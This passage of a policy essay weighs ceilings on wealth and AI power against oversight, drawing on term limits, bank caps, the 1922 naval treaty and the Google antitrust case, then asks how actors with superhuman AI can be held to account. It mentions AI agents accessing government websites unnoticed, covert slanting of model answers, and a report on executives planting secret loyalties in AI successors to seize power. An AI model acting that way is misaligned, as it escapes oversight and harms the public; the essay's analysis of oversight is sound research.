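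It is also unclear who should set the limit. If the rich already have too much influence, a vote on the limit will favour them. Icardi therefore wants the limit in place before democratic politics begins, as a precondition like the equal right to vote. She argues that imposing it this way would not dominate anyone, because equal control isn't possible without it. But somebody still has to choose the number, and on republican principles an unelected committee that chose it would itself need controlling. Icardi concedes that it is far too late to do this for wealth in existing democracies, and presents the limit as part of an ideal.

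### Objections to a limit on wealth

John McCormick agrees with Icardi about the danger. He thinks the wealthy have always been a dominating force within democracies and always will be. But he wants people to be free to run businesses and grow rich, so he would change democratic procedure rather than cap wealth. For example, he would give ordinary citizens a tribunate that the rich may not join. Icardi replies that no procedure can constrain independent power. A tribunate could veto a tax cut for billionaires, but it would worry about capital flight as much as any parliament does.

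Volacu and Dumitru object that a limit would weaken incentives. A tax of 100 per cent on everything above the line gives people no reason to earn more once they reach it, so the state collects less for those in need. The rich would also have less to give away. But a limit doesn't have to be a 100 per cent tax. Robeyns mentions rules on wages and caps on how much anyone may inherit over a lifetime. An inheritance tax could also fall lightly on what the deceased earned and heavily on what they had inherited, which would leave people a reason to work while breaking up old fortunes. How much any of these would reduce output is an empirical question.

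Volacu and Dumitru also object that a limit would not bring political equality. Suppose everyone had €100,000. One person might spend hers on a holiday while another pooled his with friends to run a campaign, and the campaigners would have more influence. Caranti and Alì report that Dick Timmer answers by treating the limit as one useful policy among several, and they complain that this makes the theory much less appealing. The example is less of a problem for Icardi, who accepts differences like this one, where the holidaymaker had the same opportunity as the campaigners and didn't use it.

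Caranti and Alì raise a more serious problem with absolute limits. The power of money to buy influence grows gradually rather than starting at some threshold, so people just under the limit can still outspend the poor by a wide margin. Lowering the limit shrinks that margin but further reduces liberty and output.

They propose to cap the *ratio* between rich and poor instead. For the United States, they suggest that nobody's income, after taxes and benefits, should exceed 29 times the average income of the poorest fifth. If that average were $20,000, the cap would be $580,000. If it rose to $25,000, the cap would rise to $725,000. The rich could keep getting richer as long as the poor did too, which would give the rich a reason to want the poor to do well. A second ratio would apply to wealth.

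A ratio is still a hard ceiling, because it applies however well the rich behave. Caranti and Alì admit that the cutoff is arbitrary, since nothing changes when someone goes from 28.9999 times the average to 29.0001, but tax brackets have the same fault. Their disagreement with Icardi is fairly small, since she also wants a relative limit but measures it against the average citizen, while they measure it against the poor.

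### Democracy as protection against capture

Samuel Bagg reaches a similar conclusion without relying on republican freedom. His *Fighting Power with Power* (2021) treats democracy mainly as a defence against *state capture*, the use of public power to serve a faction or private interest at the public's expense. Capture ranges in severity from a regulator that favours its industry to apartheid. Concentrated private power is a constant threat because any safeguard fails against a strong enough actor, and if nothing limits private power, someone will eventually become that strong.

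Bagg objects to bringing dangerous power under public control, as socialists have proposed for the means of production, because he thinks collective control is too slippery an idea to make concentrated power legitimate. Voters know little about most issues and tend to side with their own group. Even perfectly informed voters may have no common will, since one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. In practice, the people with the most resources strongly influence which options voters see and how they understand them.

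In Bagg's view, elections are valuable because they keep every government insecure. No faction has a firm hold on power, so each has a reason not to abuse it. But if leaders also controlled all the factories, newspapers, churches and universities, their opponents would have nowhere to organise, and the government would no longer be insecure. By the same reasoning, nationalising the leading AI company could be riskier than leaving it private, even in a country with honest elections.

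Bagg still wants a state strong enough to counter private power, and private organisations strong enough to resist the state. He also argues that public provision can sometimes make capture harder. In his view, American health insurance, with its private companies and complicated rules, gives industry more chances to bend policy than Europe's public systems, where voters can see who is responsible for bad care.

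Bagg prefers simple, "bright-line" regulations that leave officials little discretion. He follows Louis Brandeis, the American judge and opponent of monopoly, in treating bigness itself as a threat. If an authority waits for a company to break the law, the company may already have captured the officials who should punish it. Bagg would act earlier, for example by limiting the size of banks. His argument is close to Schemmel's case for disarmament, but it depends more on the risk that companies capture regulators at home than on what the rich might do abroad.

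Involving more citizens is not enough by itself. In *Two Fallacies of Democratic Design*, Bagg cites California's Proposition 22, in which voters took labour rights away from gig workers after technology companies had spent $205 million on the campaign. Smaller forums can be captured too, because somebody has to set the agenda and supply the experts. Bagg has more faith in organisations, such as trade unions, that build their own power against an opponent. He also supports juries of randomly chosen citizens, provided their job is narrow, such as reviewing particular official decisions after hearing both sides. The citizen boards that Aytac proposes to govern platforms' algorithms would have a much wider job, and Bagg's worries about agendas and experts would apply to them.

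*Avoiding Capture*, a review of Bagg's later book *The Dispersion of Power* (2024), praises the theory but finds it too focused on the very rich. In Northern Ireland, for example, keeping public power from serving a faction has meant restraining religious groups as well as rich people. This matters for AI because a ruler or a security service empowered by it could capture the state without being rich. Bagg's definition of capture covers such cases, but the remedies that the review describes mostly don't address them: breaking up private concentrations of power, organising the disadvantaged and redistributing wealth.

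### If the control were complete

Icardi and Bagg both argue that control over very powerful actors tends to fail. But if such control succeeded, it isn't obvious that anything would still be wrong with one company having far more power than everyone else.

Kolodny's theory of subordination seems at first to supply an objection. As Pettit explains it in his 2026 paper, one person can subordinate another by having power over her, by having more power than she does over other people, or by enjoying more esteem for no good reason. Only the first involves domination. So even if the law prevented the head of an AI company from doing anything to you, he could still rank above you because he has far more say than you over what others do.

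Kolodny thinks an inequality of this kind matters little if it is brief, confined to one part of life, easy to escape, or set within a relationship between equals. The state's power meets almost none of these conditions, and neither would the power of an AI company that hospitals, banks and ministries all depended on. Kolodny therefore sets further conditions for state officials. They must have their power for impersonal reasons and use it only for such reasons, and their decisions must also apply to themselves. Citizens must have equal opportunities to influence them, and they must answer to citizens. If officials meet these conditions, their power is no longer that of a superior.

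The company's executives might meet most of the conditions if a public board directed every important decision. The hardest condition to meet would be having an impersonal reason for their power, since having founded the company isn't one. A better reason would be that one large company served the public better than five small ones. On this account, the remedy is to make the executives more like public officials, and the company can stay the same size.

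Pettit points out that these conditions could be either rules that a constitution imposes on officials or ideals that officials choose to live up to. If they are only ideals, decent officials could end subordination just by restraining themselves, as a kind master might. Pettit thinks some of Kolodny's remarks suggest this second reading, and he notes that Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is needed at all. But Pettit is Kolodny's opponent here, and Kolodny could reply that he means binding rules. Pettit himself relies on limits that the people impose.

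So neither philosopher gives a reason to cap a power that is under full and equal control. But Kolodny's discussion of equal influence suggests that such control may be rare. Equal influence demands little if it only governs how votes are counted, since a permanent minority could have it and still lose every time. Extending it to informal influence would require an economic system that strengthened the weak against the strong, which Kolodny doubts is feasible. If complete control includes this fuller kind of equal influence, it may itself require something like Icardi's limit. The case for a ceiling therefore depends on whether great power can escape control in practice.

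### From wealth to AI

Icardi's premise about equal opportunity for influence applies unchanged to AI because it doesn't specify where the influence comes from. Her other premises depend on the specific ways wealth bypasses formal rules, and AI doesn't work in all of those ways.

The concern about *campaign money* applies to AI too, but only because AI companies and their founders are rich. Limits on donations or personal fortunes would address it more directly than a limit on AI.

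AI can give the companies that control it more power to *shape opinion* than wealth alone does. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) describes AI as becoming the lens through which citizens read, deliberate and decide, while a few private firms write its rules. A rich man who wants to change minds has to pay for advertisements or a think tank, and others can see the results. A company whose model answers millions of questions a day could slant its answers on one subject at almost no cost. Each user would see only their own conversation, and the change would not appear in a register of donations.

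But Schemmel's complaint about intrusion is weaker for AI models than for wealth. Inspectors can test a model with the same question thousands of times without invading anyone's privacy, because they are testing a company's product. Privacy becomes a problem only if they need to read the model's conversations with real users.

AI changes the form of *independent power*. Rich people have this power largely because they can take their capital elsewhere. AI has been moving into ever larger data centres, as *All Watched Over* (2026) points out, and these are hard to move abroad. But a company could still threaten to build its next one in another country. A government that runs its ministries on one company's systems will also be wary of angering that company, even if the company never threatens anything. Formal rules work better against this dependence than against capital flight, since a state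 can require a company to keep supplying its customers, much as it does with electricity suppliers. But it would be hard to prove that a company had quietly given a ministry a worse model than it gave everyone else.

Bagg warns that regulators who try to fine-tune an industry often depend on it for information and come to share its outlook. This reliance on industry expertise is probably a bigger problem for AI than for wealth, because much of the relevant knowledge is inside the AI companies. A simple limit might require less of their help than detailed rules about conduct, which counts in favour of a ceiling.

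Icardi's argument also requires a very large gap between the powerful and everyone else. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that leads in data and computing power reinforce themselves, so that concentration would be almost impossible to reverse once established. According to the paper, five companies control the models on which most other AI products depend. If the forecast is right, a ceiling imposed late may have no effect. Icardi demands that the limit come first, which she thinks is hopeless for existing wealth. Her demand might then be more practical for AI, provided the leading companies don't already have enough influence to prevent it.

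The argument from *surplus* does not apply to AI. Robeyns can say that money above the riches line does nothing for its owner's flourishing, but computing power above a limit might be used to diagnose hospital patients or design drugs. The objection about incentives is stronger for AI than for wealth, because a ceiling could deprive the public of something it values.

The objection that a limit would not work is also stronger for computing power than for wealth. Money buys nearly every other kind of advantage, so a limit on money restricts many of them at once, whereas computing power is only one ingredient of AI. *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a society of equally brilliant artificial minds that caps how much computing power each may hold. It predicts that the advantage would move to better data, more efficient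 algorithms or influence over whoever writes the rules. This is only a thought experiment, but it identifies a weakness in a ceiling on a single resource. Timmer's answer about wealth would apply here too, since a limit that closes one route can still be worth having alongside measures against the others.

So far the argument has been about companies and rich individuals. Heads of government don't need any of Christiano's routes, because they already make the decisions that others try to influence. Icardi's reasoning gives little guidance on them, but Bagg's implies that a ceiling on companies but not the state would shift the balance towards the state and could leave citizens with fewer places from which to resist it.

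Icardi acknowledges that her limit applies only within a country. Schemmel's comparison with disarmament also fits less well between countries. A government can disarm everyone within its borders at once, but a country that limits its own AI while a rival does not may be giving up its only protection.

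## How have ceilings and oversight fared against powerful actors?

Icardi and Bagg expect very powerful actors to escape democratic control, but such actors can also escape a hard ceiling. Governments have tried both remedies on presidents, banks, navies and technology companies, and the results give some idea of how each remedy fails.

### Presidents and term limits

Term limits offer the most evidence about ceilings because so many countries have them. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveyed nearly every country whose constitution limited presidential terms at any point after 2000. Up to August 2018, it found 234 occasions, in 106 countries, when a president's last permitted term ran out. It found 60 attempts to get round the limit, and 40 succeeded.

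Versteeg and her co-authors say about a third of presidents tried to stay past their term limits, though 60 out of 234 is closer to a quarter. By the raw counts, the limits failed about one time in six. When they exclude the strongest democracies, the share of leaders who tried rises to about half. Two in three attempts succeeded, so the limits probably failed about a third of the time in those countries.

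Term limits sometimes deter leaders while leaving little evidence that they did. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay in office, but said he did not pursue it because he knew it would never work. The survey does not count this as an attempt to stay on.

The leaders who did try used five main strategies:

| Strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
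| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Getting courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor they hoped to control | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

None of them ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because a term limit is a clear rule. Anyone can count the years, so an open breach would be easy for opponents to attack. China's government routinely violates the free-speech clause of its constitution without amending it. But before Xi Jinping stayed past ten years as president, the Communist Party had the constitution changed, with 2,958 of the 2,964 legislators voting in favour.

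Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court to stop one of these attempts to evade term limits. In 2010 it prevented Álvaro Uribe from running for a third term, after a constitutional amendment had already allowed him a second. Niger's court also tried, but failed. In 30 per cent of the successful evasions, courts helped the president, sometimes by interpreting the limit in a way that nullified it. This is roughly what one would expect from Bagg's account of capture.

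The attempts that failed usually did so because the public resisted. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliaments. In Zambia, Frederick Chiluba pushed for an amendment that would have kept him in office, then dropped it the day before it was due in parliament because he realised he might lose.

Lovett and Pettit's point that people need an obvious plan before they can act together helps explain this. The end of a president's term gives them one, because everybody knows the date and knows that others know it. So term limits have worked largely by making popular control easier, and they have worked poorly where the public was weak.

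An amendment is also very public, which gives the opposition something to organise against. New constitutions, court rulings and election delays succeeded in 13 of 14 attempts. Those numbers are small, and a president who can rely on the judges is probably hard to remove anyway, so the method may explain less of the success than it seems to.

Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a term limit that bars them temporarily than one that bars them for good, because they can hope to return. Their absence also gives other parties a chance to grow stronger. A president could still keep control through a successor, as Vladimir Putin did when he made way for Dmitry Medvedev in 2008 and came back four years later. But two-thirds of the leaders who tried this failed, so Putin's case may not be typical.

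### Banks and the 10 per cent limits

The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 made it easier for American banks to open branches across state lines. It also barred any merger that would take a bank above 10 per cent of the country's deposits, or in which the buyer was already above that level, as Kirkel explains in *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks* (2023). In 2010, after the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act added a similar limit on liabilities, which are everything a company owes, including deposits and bonds. No company may take over another if the combined firm would hold more than 10 per cent of the liabilities of all financial companies.

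Both limits apply only to growth by acquisition. A bank that passes 10 per cent by attracting more customers can go on growing. This makes the limits much weaker than a hard ceiling on size, which would force the bank to turn depositors away or sell some of its business.

Within their narrow scope, the limits seem to have worked for some time. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo have been above the deposit threshold since 2014, partly because of banks they bought during the crisis, according to Fortune (2023). A separate Fortune (2023) article concludes that the 1994 rule essentially stopped the three from buying rival banks for a decade. The three banks still grew. According to an estimate Kirkel quotes, the 20 largest of about 4,500 American banks hold about 70 per cent of deposits.

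First Republic, a large regional bank, collapsed in the spring of 2023. Its deposits had fallen from $176.4 billion at the end of 2022 to $104.5 billion three months later. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, took the bank over and on 1 May sold almost all of it to JPMorgan, already the country's biggest bank. JPMorgan gained about $92 billion in deposits, according to S&P Global.

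JPMorgan's purchase was legal under the 1994 limit because the law exempts the purchase of a bank that is "in default or in danger of default". The 2010 limit has a similar exemption, which requires the Federal Reserve's consent. JPMorgan's executives described waivers for failed banks as typical.

The FDIC also had a legal duty to choose the bid that would cost its insurance fund least. An unnamed source in InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan to acquire failed regional bank First Republic* said the other bids would have cost several billion dollars more. Better Markets (2024), an advocacy group that favours stricter financial regulation, objects that the lowest-cost rule gives an advantage to the largest banks, which have bigger balance sheets and more experience of mergers.

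The exemption is defensible, since a disorderly bank failure can hurt many people. But it lifts the 10 per cent ceiling in a crisis, when the biggest bank has its greatest advantage over other buyers. A legislature that capped AI companies would be tempted to make the same exception, because if a company that ran hospital systems went bankrupt, the market leader would probably be the quickest and cheapest rescuer.

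### Navies and the Washington treaty

Countries have no government above them to approve or block their growth, so a ceiling on their power has to come from something else, such as a treaty. The best-known example is the Washington Naval Treaty, which the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed in February 1922 to stop a race to build battleships.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000 (a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3), and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty also set separate totals for aircraft carriers and limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns.

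These limits led the three largest naval powers to scrap or cancel dozens of capital ships, including some already under construction, and to nearly stop building new ones for over a decade. Few other ceilings have made powerful actors give up so much of what they already had.

The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each country had to tell the others when it began a capital ship and how large the ship would be. Otherwise they relied on naval attachés, spies and the difficulty of hiding a battleship. This worked fairly well for battleships. Cheating was easier with cruisers, because outsiders could not easily tell whether a ship weighed the permitted 10,000 tons or somewhat more, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the limit.

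The larger problem with cruisers was a gap in the treaty, which limited the size of each one but not how many a country could build. The race moved to cruisers built right up to the 10,000-ton limit. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted overall limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines only in a second treaty, signed in London in 1930.

Many Japanese naval officers had resented the lower ratio from the start, and in the 1930s they prevailed over the politicians and admirals who supported it. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. A year later Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

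The treaty's ceiling lasted almost fifteen years, a fairly long time for an agreement among rivals. It held as long as each government preferred the limits to an arms race. Japan had good reasons to accept them at first. The much richer United States could have outbuilt it, and the Americans and British promised not to add fortifications to most of their bases in the western Pacific. In republican terms, the treaty made the balance of reciprocal power cheaper to maintain, but no one could have enforced it against a major power that had decided to leave.

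### Google and supervised conduct

A court has far more authority over a company than countries have over one another, and the American case against Google's search monopoly shows how a court may choose to use that authority. The Justice Department and 11 states sued in October 2020 over contracts under which Google paid browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it the exclusive default search engine on their products.

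Google had been paying Apple for exclusivity since 2005. By 2021, all such contracts cost Google $26.3 billion a year, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). Google's share of American searches was 80 per cent in 2009 and nearly 90 per cent in 2020. Its closest rival, Microsoft's Bing, had 6 per cent. In August 2024 a court ruled that the contracts had illegally protected Google's monopoly.

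American law allows a monopoly as long as the company doesn't get or keep it unfairly. A break-up would therefore have been a response to Google's misconduct. A hard ceiling would have applied even if Google had won every user fairly, and this difference explains much of what the court did next.

The government asked the court to make Google sell Chrome, its web browser, and to keep the option of ordering a sale of Android, its phone operating system, later. Judge Amit Mehta refused both requests in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Under the precedents he followed, a more drastic remedy needs stronger proof that illegal conduct caused the monopoly. Google's illegal contracts had helped it considerably, but so had a better search engine and years of investment. After two trials, Mehta could not find that the contracts had contributed enough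 to the monopoly to justify a break-up.

Mehta also thought that a forced sale of Chrome was a poor fit for the offence. Google had not used Chrome to impose any of the illegal restraints, and more than 80 per cent of Chrome's users live outside the United States, while the case concerned the US market. The government also had not shown that milder remedies would fail. Because Chrome relies on Google's servers, security systems and engineers, Mehta expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky" and probably to leave users with a worse browser. The government's own economist estimated that a sale would move only 7 per cent of the market to rivals.

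A fixed ceiling on market share would have spared the court the argument about what caused the monopoly, but Chrome would have been no easier to separate from Google. Whoever enforces a ceiling still has to decide which parts of a company to remove and whether those parts can survive alone.

The court chose to supervise Google's conduct for six years instead. Google may no longer make exclusive deals for its search engine, browser or AI assistants, and its partners must be free to change their defaults every year. It has to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. For five years it must also supply them with search results, which they can use for up to 40 per cent of their users' queries in the first year. A technical committee helps the court and the government enforce these terms. But Mehta rejected clauses against circumvention and retaliation as too vague, which may make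 it harder to deal with unforeseen loopholes.

He also let Google go on paying for default placement, provided the deals are not exclusive. The government's economist had estimated that a ban on payments could move 31 per cent of searches to competitors, but Mehta found the figure too speculative. He worried that a ban would severely harm the browser makers and phone companies that depend partly on Google's payments. Their dependence on Google thus became a reason not to restrain it. This is much like the independent power that Christiano attributes to the rich.

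The US Department of Justice is appealing this part of the decision, arguing that restoring competition should have taken priority over the interests of Google's partners. It is not appealing the refusal to break up the company. Mehta has said he could reconsider a payment ban if competition doesn't recover.

The process has been slow. The court entered its final judgment in December 2025, more than five years after the complaint. Google appealed the next month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). In May 2026 Mehta declined to suspend the data-sharing rules during the appeal, partly because they were still months from taking effect, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Both sides have asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ.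 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports. They still disagree about what the order requires, and Google has told the court that the government's proposed measures go further than the judge intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Overseers also depend on evidence controlled by the company they oversee. The US Department of Justice accuses Google of systematically destroying internal messages, even for several years after it was legally required to keep them, and of training employees not to create "bad" evidence. The government won anyway, but it might have lost to a company that was better at hiding its conduct.

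The delay had one advantage in that the court could take account of new technology. No witness at the first trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but by the remedy hearings they had become central. The order covers Google's chatbot and lets some AI companies use Google's search data. A ceiling on search traffic written in 2020 would probably not have covered chatbots.

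Other American judges have been just as reluctant to break up technology companies. After a federal judge in Virginia left Google's advertising business intact, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reported that the government's antitrust agencies had failed in all three of their attempts.

### Selling assets or regulating conduct

A single lawsuit can't show whether break-ups work better than rules on conduct. Merger decisions offer more cases, because regulators often let companies merge on condition that they sell part of the business or obey certain rules afterwards.

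In 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that review mergers, published a study of 89 such orders from 2006 to 2012. It examined 50 of them in detail, largely through interviews with the companies involved. It counted an order as successful if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it within two or three years. Every sale of a complete, working business met this standard. Sales of selected assets, such as a few products or factories, succeeded about 70 per cent of the time.

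The difference makes sense because a buyer of selected assets has to supply whatever is missing, such as staff, suppliers or software. Chrome would have been much closer to a bundle of assets than to a complete business, as would probably a warehouse of AI chips sold without the engineers who know how to train models on them.

The study provides less evidence about conduct rules, which the Commission used mainly for a few mergers between companies at different stages of production, such as a manufacturer and its distributor. The Commission judged those orders successful too. It was also evaluating its own work, though it did report failures.

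The economist John Kwoka made the comparison more directly in his book *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2015), which pools published studies of price changes after American mergers. On average, prices rose more when regulators had relied on conduct rules than when they had required sales of assets. Kwoka argues that conduct rules require a company to act against its own interest for years while an outside agency with less information tries to watch it. He argues that a sale needs little supervision afterward because it changes the company's incentives.

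That argument is persuasive, but it rests on little data. Two economists at the Commission replied that Kwoka had very few mergers with remedies, and that the studies he pooled covered only a small number of industries. Regulators also don't assign remedies at random. If they use conduct rules when the merging firms have nothing convenient to sell, those mergers may have been harder to fix in the first place.

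### When each remedy has held

Powerful actors rarely breached the ceilings outright, though some cruisers were overweight. They mostly found a lawful way through or around the limit. Presidents amended constitutions, JPMorgan used an exemption, and Japan gave notice that it would leave its treaty. Anyone designing a ceiling should therefore worry about lawful ways to escape it at least as much as about detecting cheats. They should also worry about growth in whatever the ceiling leaves out, since navies built more cruisers and banks attracted more deposits.

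The ceilings held best when a breach was easy to see and somebody outside the actor's control was ready to stop it. The bank limits have an advantage over the others because regulators have to approve a merger beforehand, so a bank can't first grow too large by merging and then use its new strength to defend the merger. A president near the end of a term already commands the police and may have appointed the judges, so enforcing the term limit falls mainly to the crowd outside parliament. When a state exceeds a naval limit, enforcement falls to another state's navy.

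Timing also seems to matter. A president takes office knowing when the term will end, so leaving on time means giving up nothing the law had promised. The bank limits came after some banks were already large, and Congress did not make them shrink. This modestly supports Icardi's view that a limit should be in place before anyone has outgrown it. The naval treaty is an exception because it made countries scrap ships they already had or were building, but they agreed to do so together, and each gained from the others' cuts.

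Oversight has a better chance when the overseer is clearly stronger than the actor and the harm can be dealt with later. Google is among the richest companies in the world, yet a judge could rewrite its contracts and order it to hand data to its rivals. The court could also adjust its remedy to facts that nobody had foreseen. But Google kept its dominant position throughout the case, and the six-year order will end whether or not competition has returned, unless the court extends it. Such a process would be too slow to stop a power that could do irreversible harm within months.

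These cases cannot establish which remedy is better in general, because none of them tests both on comparable actors. Even the term-limit survey, by far the broadest evidence, includes no comparison group of presidents who faced strong oversight but no limit. Countries also choose whether to adopt term limits, and those with healthy parties, a free press and an alert public are more likely to obey them and might have removed a bad president anyway. The weak record of courts may also be misleading, because presidents who expected judges to stop them would often not have tried, and the survey would record no attempt for a court to block.

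The other examples are famous partly because they ended badly or took a long time. Few people write about a conduct rule that a company followed for ten years, or a merger that a bank never proposed because of the 10 per cent limit. Failures of oversight may also be harder to notice than failures of a ceiling. Everyone can see when a president stays past the last permitted term, but a company that successfully misleads its regulator looks like one that obeys the rules.

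## Can an actor with superhuman AI still be held to account?

In the Google case, a court could demand the company's records, question its executives and rewrite its contracts. A court would find all of this harder with an actor that controls superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at most of the thinking that matters for gaining or checking power.

Accountability has three steps: disclosure, justification and sanction. They follow a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens that writers on AI often use. Under this definition, as reported in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025), the actor answers to a forum, such as a court, regulator or parliament, which can ask questions and pass judgment.

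The steps support one another. According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), a forum that finds an answer incomplete can ask for more, and the threat of a sanction can compel the actor to take part. Without that threat, a company would have little reason to open its files.

### Disclosure

American AI companies have so far promised the government rather little disclosure. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest companies signed commitments at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the commitments leave audits to the companies' own boards and name no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Outside audits are better than self-inspection, but an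 auditor is not a forum in Bovens's sense unless it can impose consequences or report to someone who can.

A company also can't disclose what it doesn't know. Görgen reports that in mid-2026 OpenAI's AI agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the US securities regulator, and the company did not notice at the time. It confirmed the intrusion in September.

Investigators have long relied on a company's employees, who write incriminating messages and sometimes become whistleblowers. A company staffed mostly by AI would have fewer such employees. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that such a company could develop weapons with no employee to expose the project. It also describes how a chief executive could create *secret loyalties* by ordering his AI systems to make their successors covertly loyal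 to him. No other human would need to know. Testers might well miss these loyalties, especially if the company's technology were far ahead of their own.

AI could also make an actor easier to hold to account. A company can log every instruction given to an AI system, whereas nobody logs executives' informal conversations. An inspector with complete logs might therefore learn more about an AI workforce than a court learns about a human one. But the law would have to require companies to keep the logs, and somebody would have to read them.

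An overseer can have another AI check an AI's work, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that someone must then verify the second AI's work. As long as a person bears the responsibility, a human reviewer must do the final check, and that reviewer can only read so much. Human inspectors also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, so very accurate output can take more effort to verify than mediocre output.

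### Justification and the limits of understanding

Even if the company discloses everything, its overseers may not be able to follow it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, claims that theories of government have never allowed for this, because they assume a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern, which he calls cognitive comparability. John Rawls wanted governments to justify their power with reasons that all citizens could assess. Pettit's idea of contestation requires people to recognise when someone interferes with them arbitrarily. Even Joseph Raz, who allowed people to follow an authority whose reasoning they couldn't reconstruct, expected them to be able to judge its track record.

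Rost imagines a single AI, far more capable than any human institution, that holds limited powers under a constitution. Humans can override it, and they must renew its mandate from time to time. He also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He draws up six tests from political theory and AI safety research, tries each one on an existing institution and then applies them all to this AI:

| Test | What it asks | Existing institution | Verdict on the governing AI |
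|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can it justify its authority to citizens? | Algorithms in criminal sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Emergency powers | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control it? | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
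| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels can't? | EU subsidiarity checks | Fails, but better design may help |
| Resilience | Can the system survive its failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design may help |

Accountability is not among the four failures. Rost thinks research on how AI models work internally might help preserve it. But he adds that his label may understate the problem, because the parts of accountability could fail together.

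A central bank may be vague about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else next time, so a strong check makes up for a weak one. Rost argues that with a vastly more capable AI, all the checks would weaken at once, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate performance for themselves. Without that ability, they couldn't interpret what the AI discloses, test its justifications or tell when a penalty is warranted. He argues that legitimacy and non-domination depend on the same ability.

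Accountability depends heavily on why overseers can't follow the AI's reasoning. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, even though its maker kept the method a trade secret. The program was a simple statistical model, and later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers. Rost calls this kind of barrier opacity, and disclosure or better tools could remove it. Incomprehensibility would be worse, because nobody could follow the reasoning even with full access to it. Rost expects superhuman AI to be incomprehensible but concedes that if it proved merely opaque, the failure of legitimacy would become a technical problem too.

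This is one author's framework, and Rost himself raises the obvious objection that it settles the answer in advance, because tests that require citizens to understand their rulers are bound to fail a ruler nobody can understand. He replies that the tests give varied results on existing institutions. That is true, but the weak point is his definition of the gap in capability. He calls the gap "radical" once the overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough to sustain the usual checks, so it follows more or less by definition that the checks fail when the gap is radical. Whether superhuman AI would create such a gap remains open, and there are a few reasons to doubt that it always would.

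People can often check an answer they could not have found. For example, anyone can multiply two large numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a third, even if a computer took months to find them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes formal work on debate and similar arrangements in which a simple algorithm, with only a few human judgments, is guaranteed to catch a wrong claim from a much stronger system. Rost would probably reply that public decisions are rarely so easy to check. There is no comparable test of whether a hospital really had to lose its access to computing power. An AI that runs part of an economy also changes the conditions by which people would judge it, and may influence the statistics they rely on.

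Rost's AI also governs in its own right, whereas the actors here are people who use AI. A chief executive is no harder to understand than anyone else. A court can ask what he told the system to do and why, and everyone can understand why it is wrong to order that a model's answers be slanted before an election, however clever the method. But if he followed the AI's advice and can't explain it, his overseers face Rost's problem too.

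Finally, sanctions do not depend only on understanding. Judges fine companies whose technology they barely understand, and the fines work because banks, bailiffs and the companies' own staff respect the court. Superhuman AI may undermine that respect by changing whose cooperation the actor needs, rather than by being hard to understand.

### Can weaker judges assess stronger systems?

Researchers can test part of Rost's argument by asking people, or weak AI models, to judge the work of stronger models. They often compare *consultancy*, in which the judge hears one adviser argue for a single answer, with *debate*, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers. A regulator that listens only to the company's own AI is like the judge in a consultancy.

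*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five such experiments with 507 people. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, participants had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. In the basic debate condition, participants chose between two statements, read an exchange in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one, and chose again. About half of all participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

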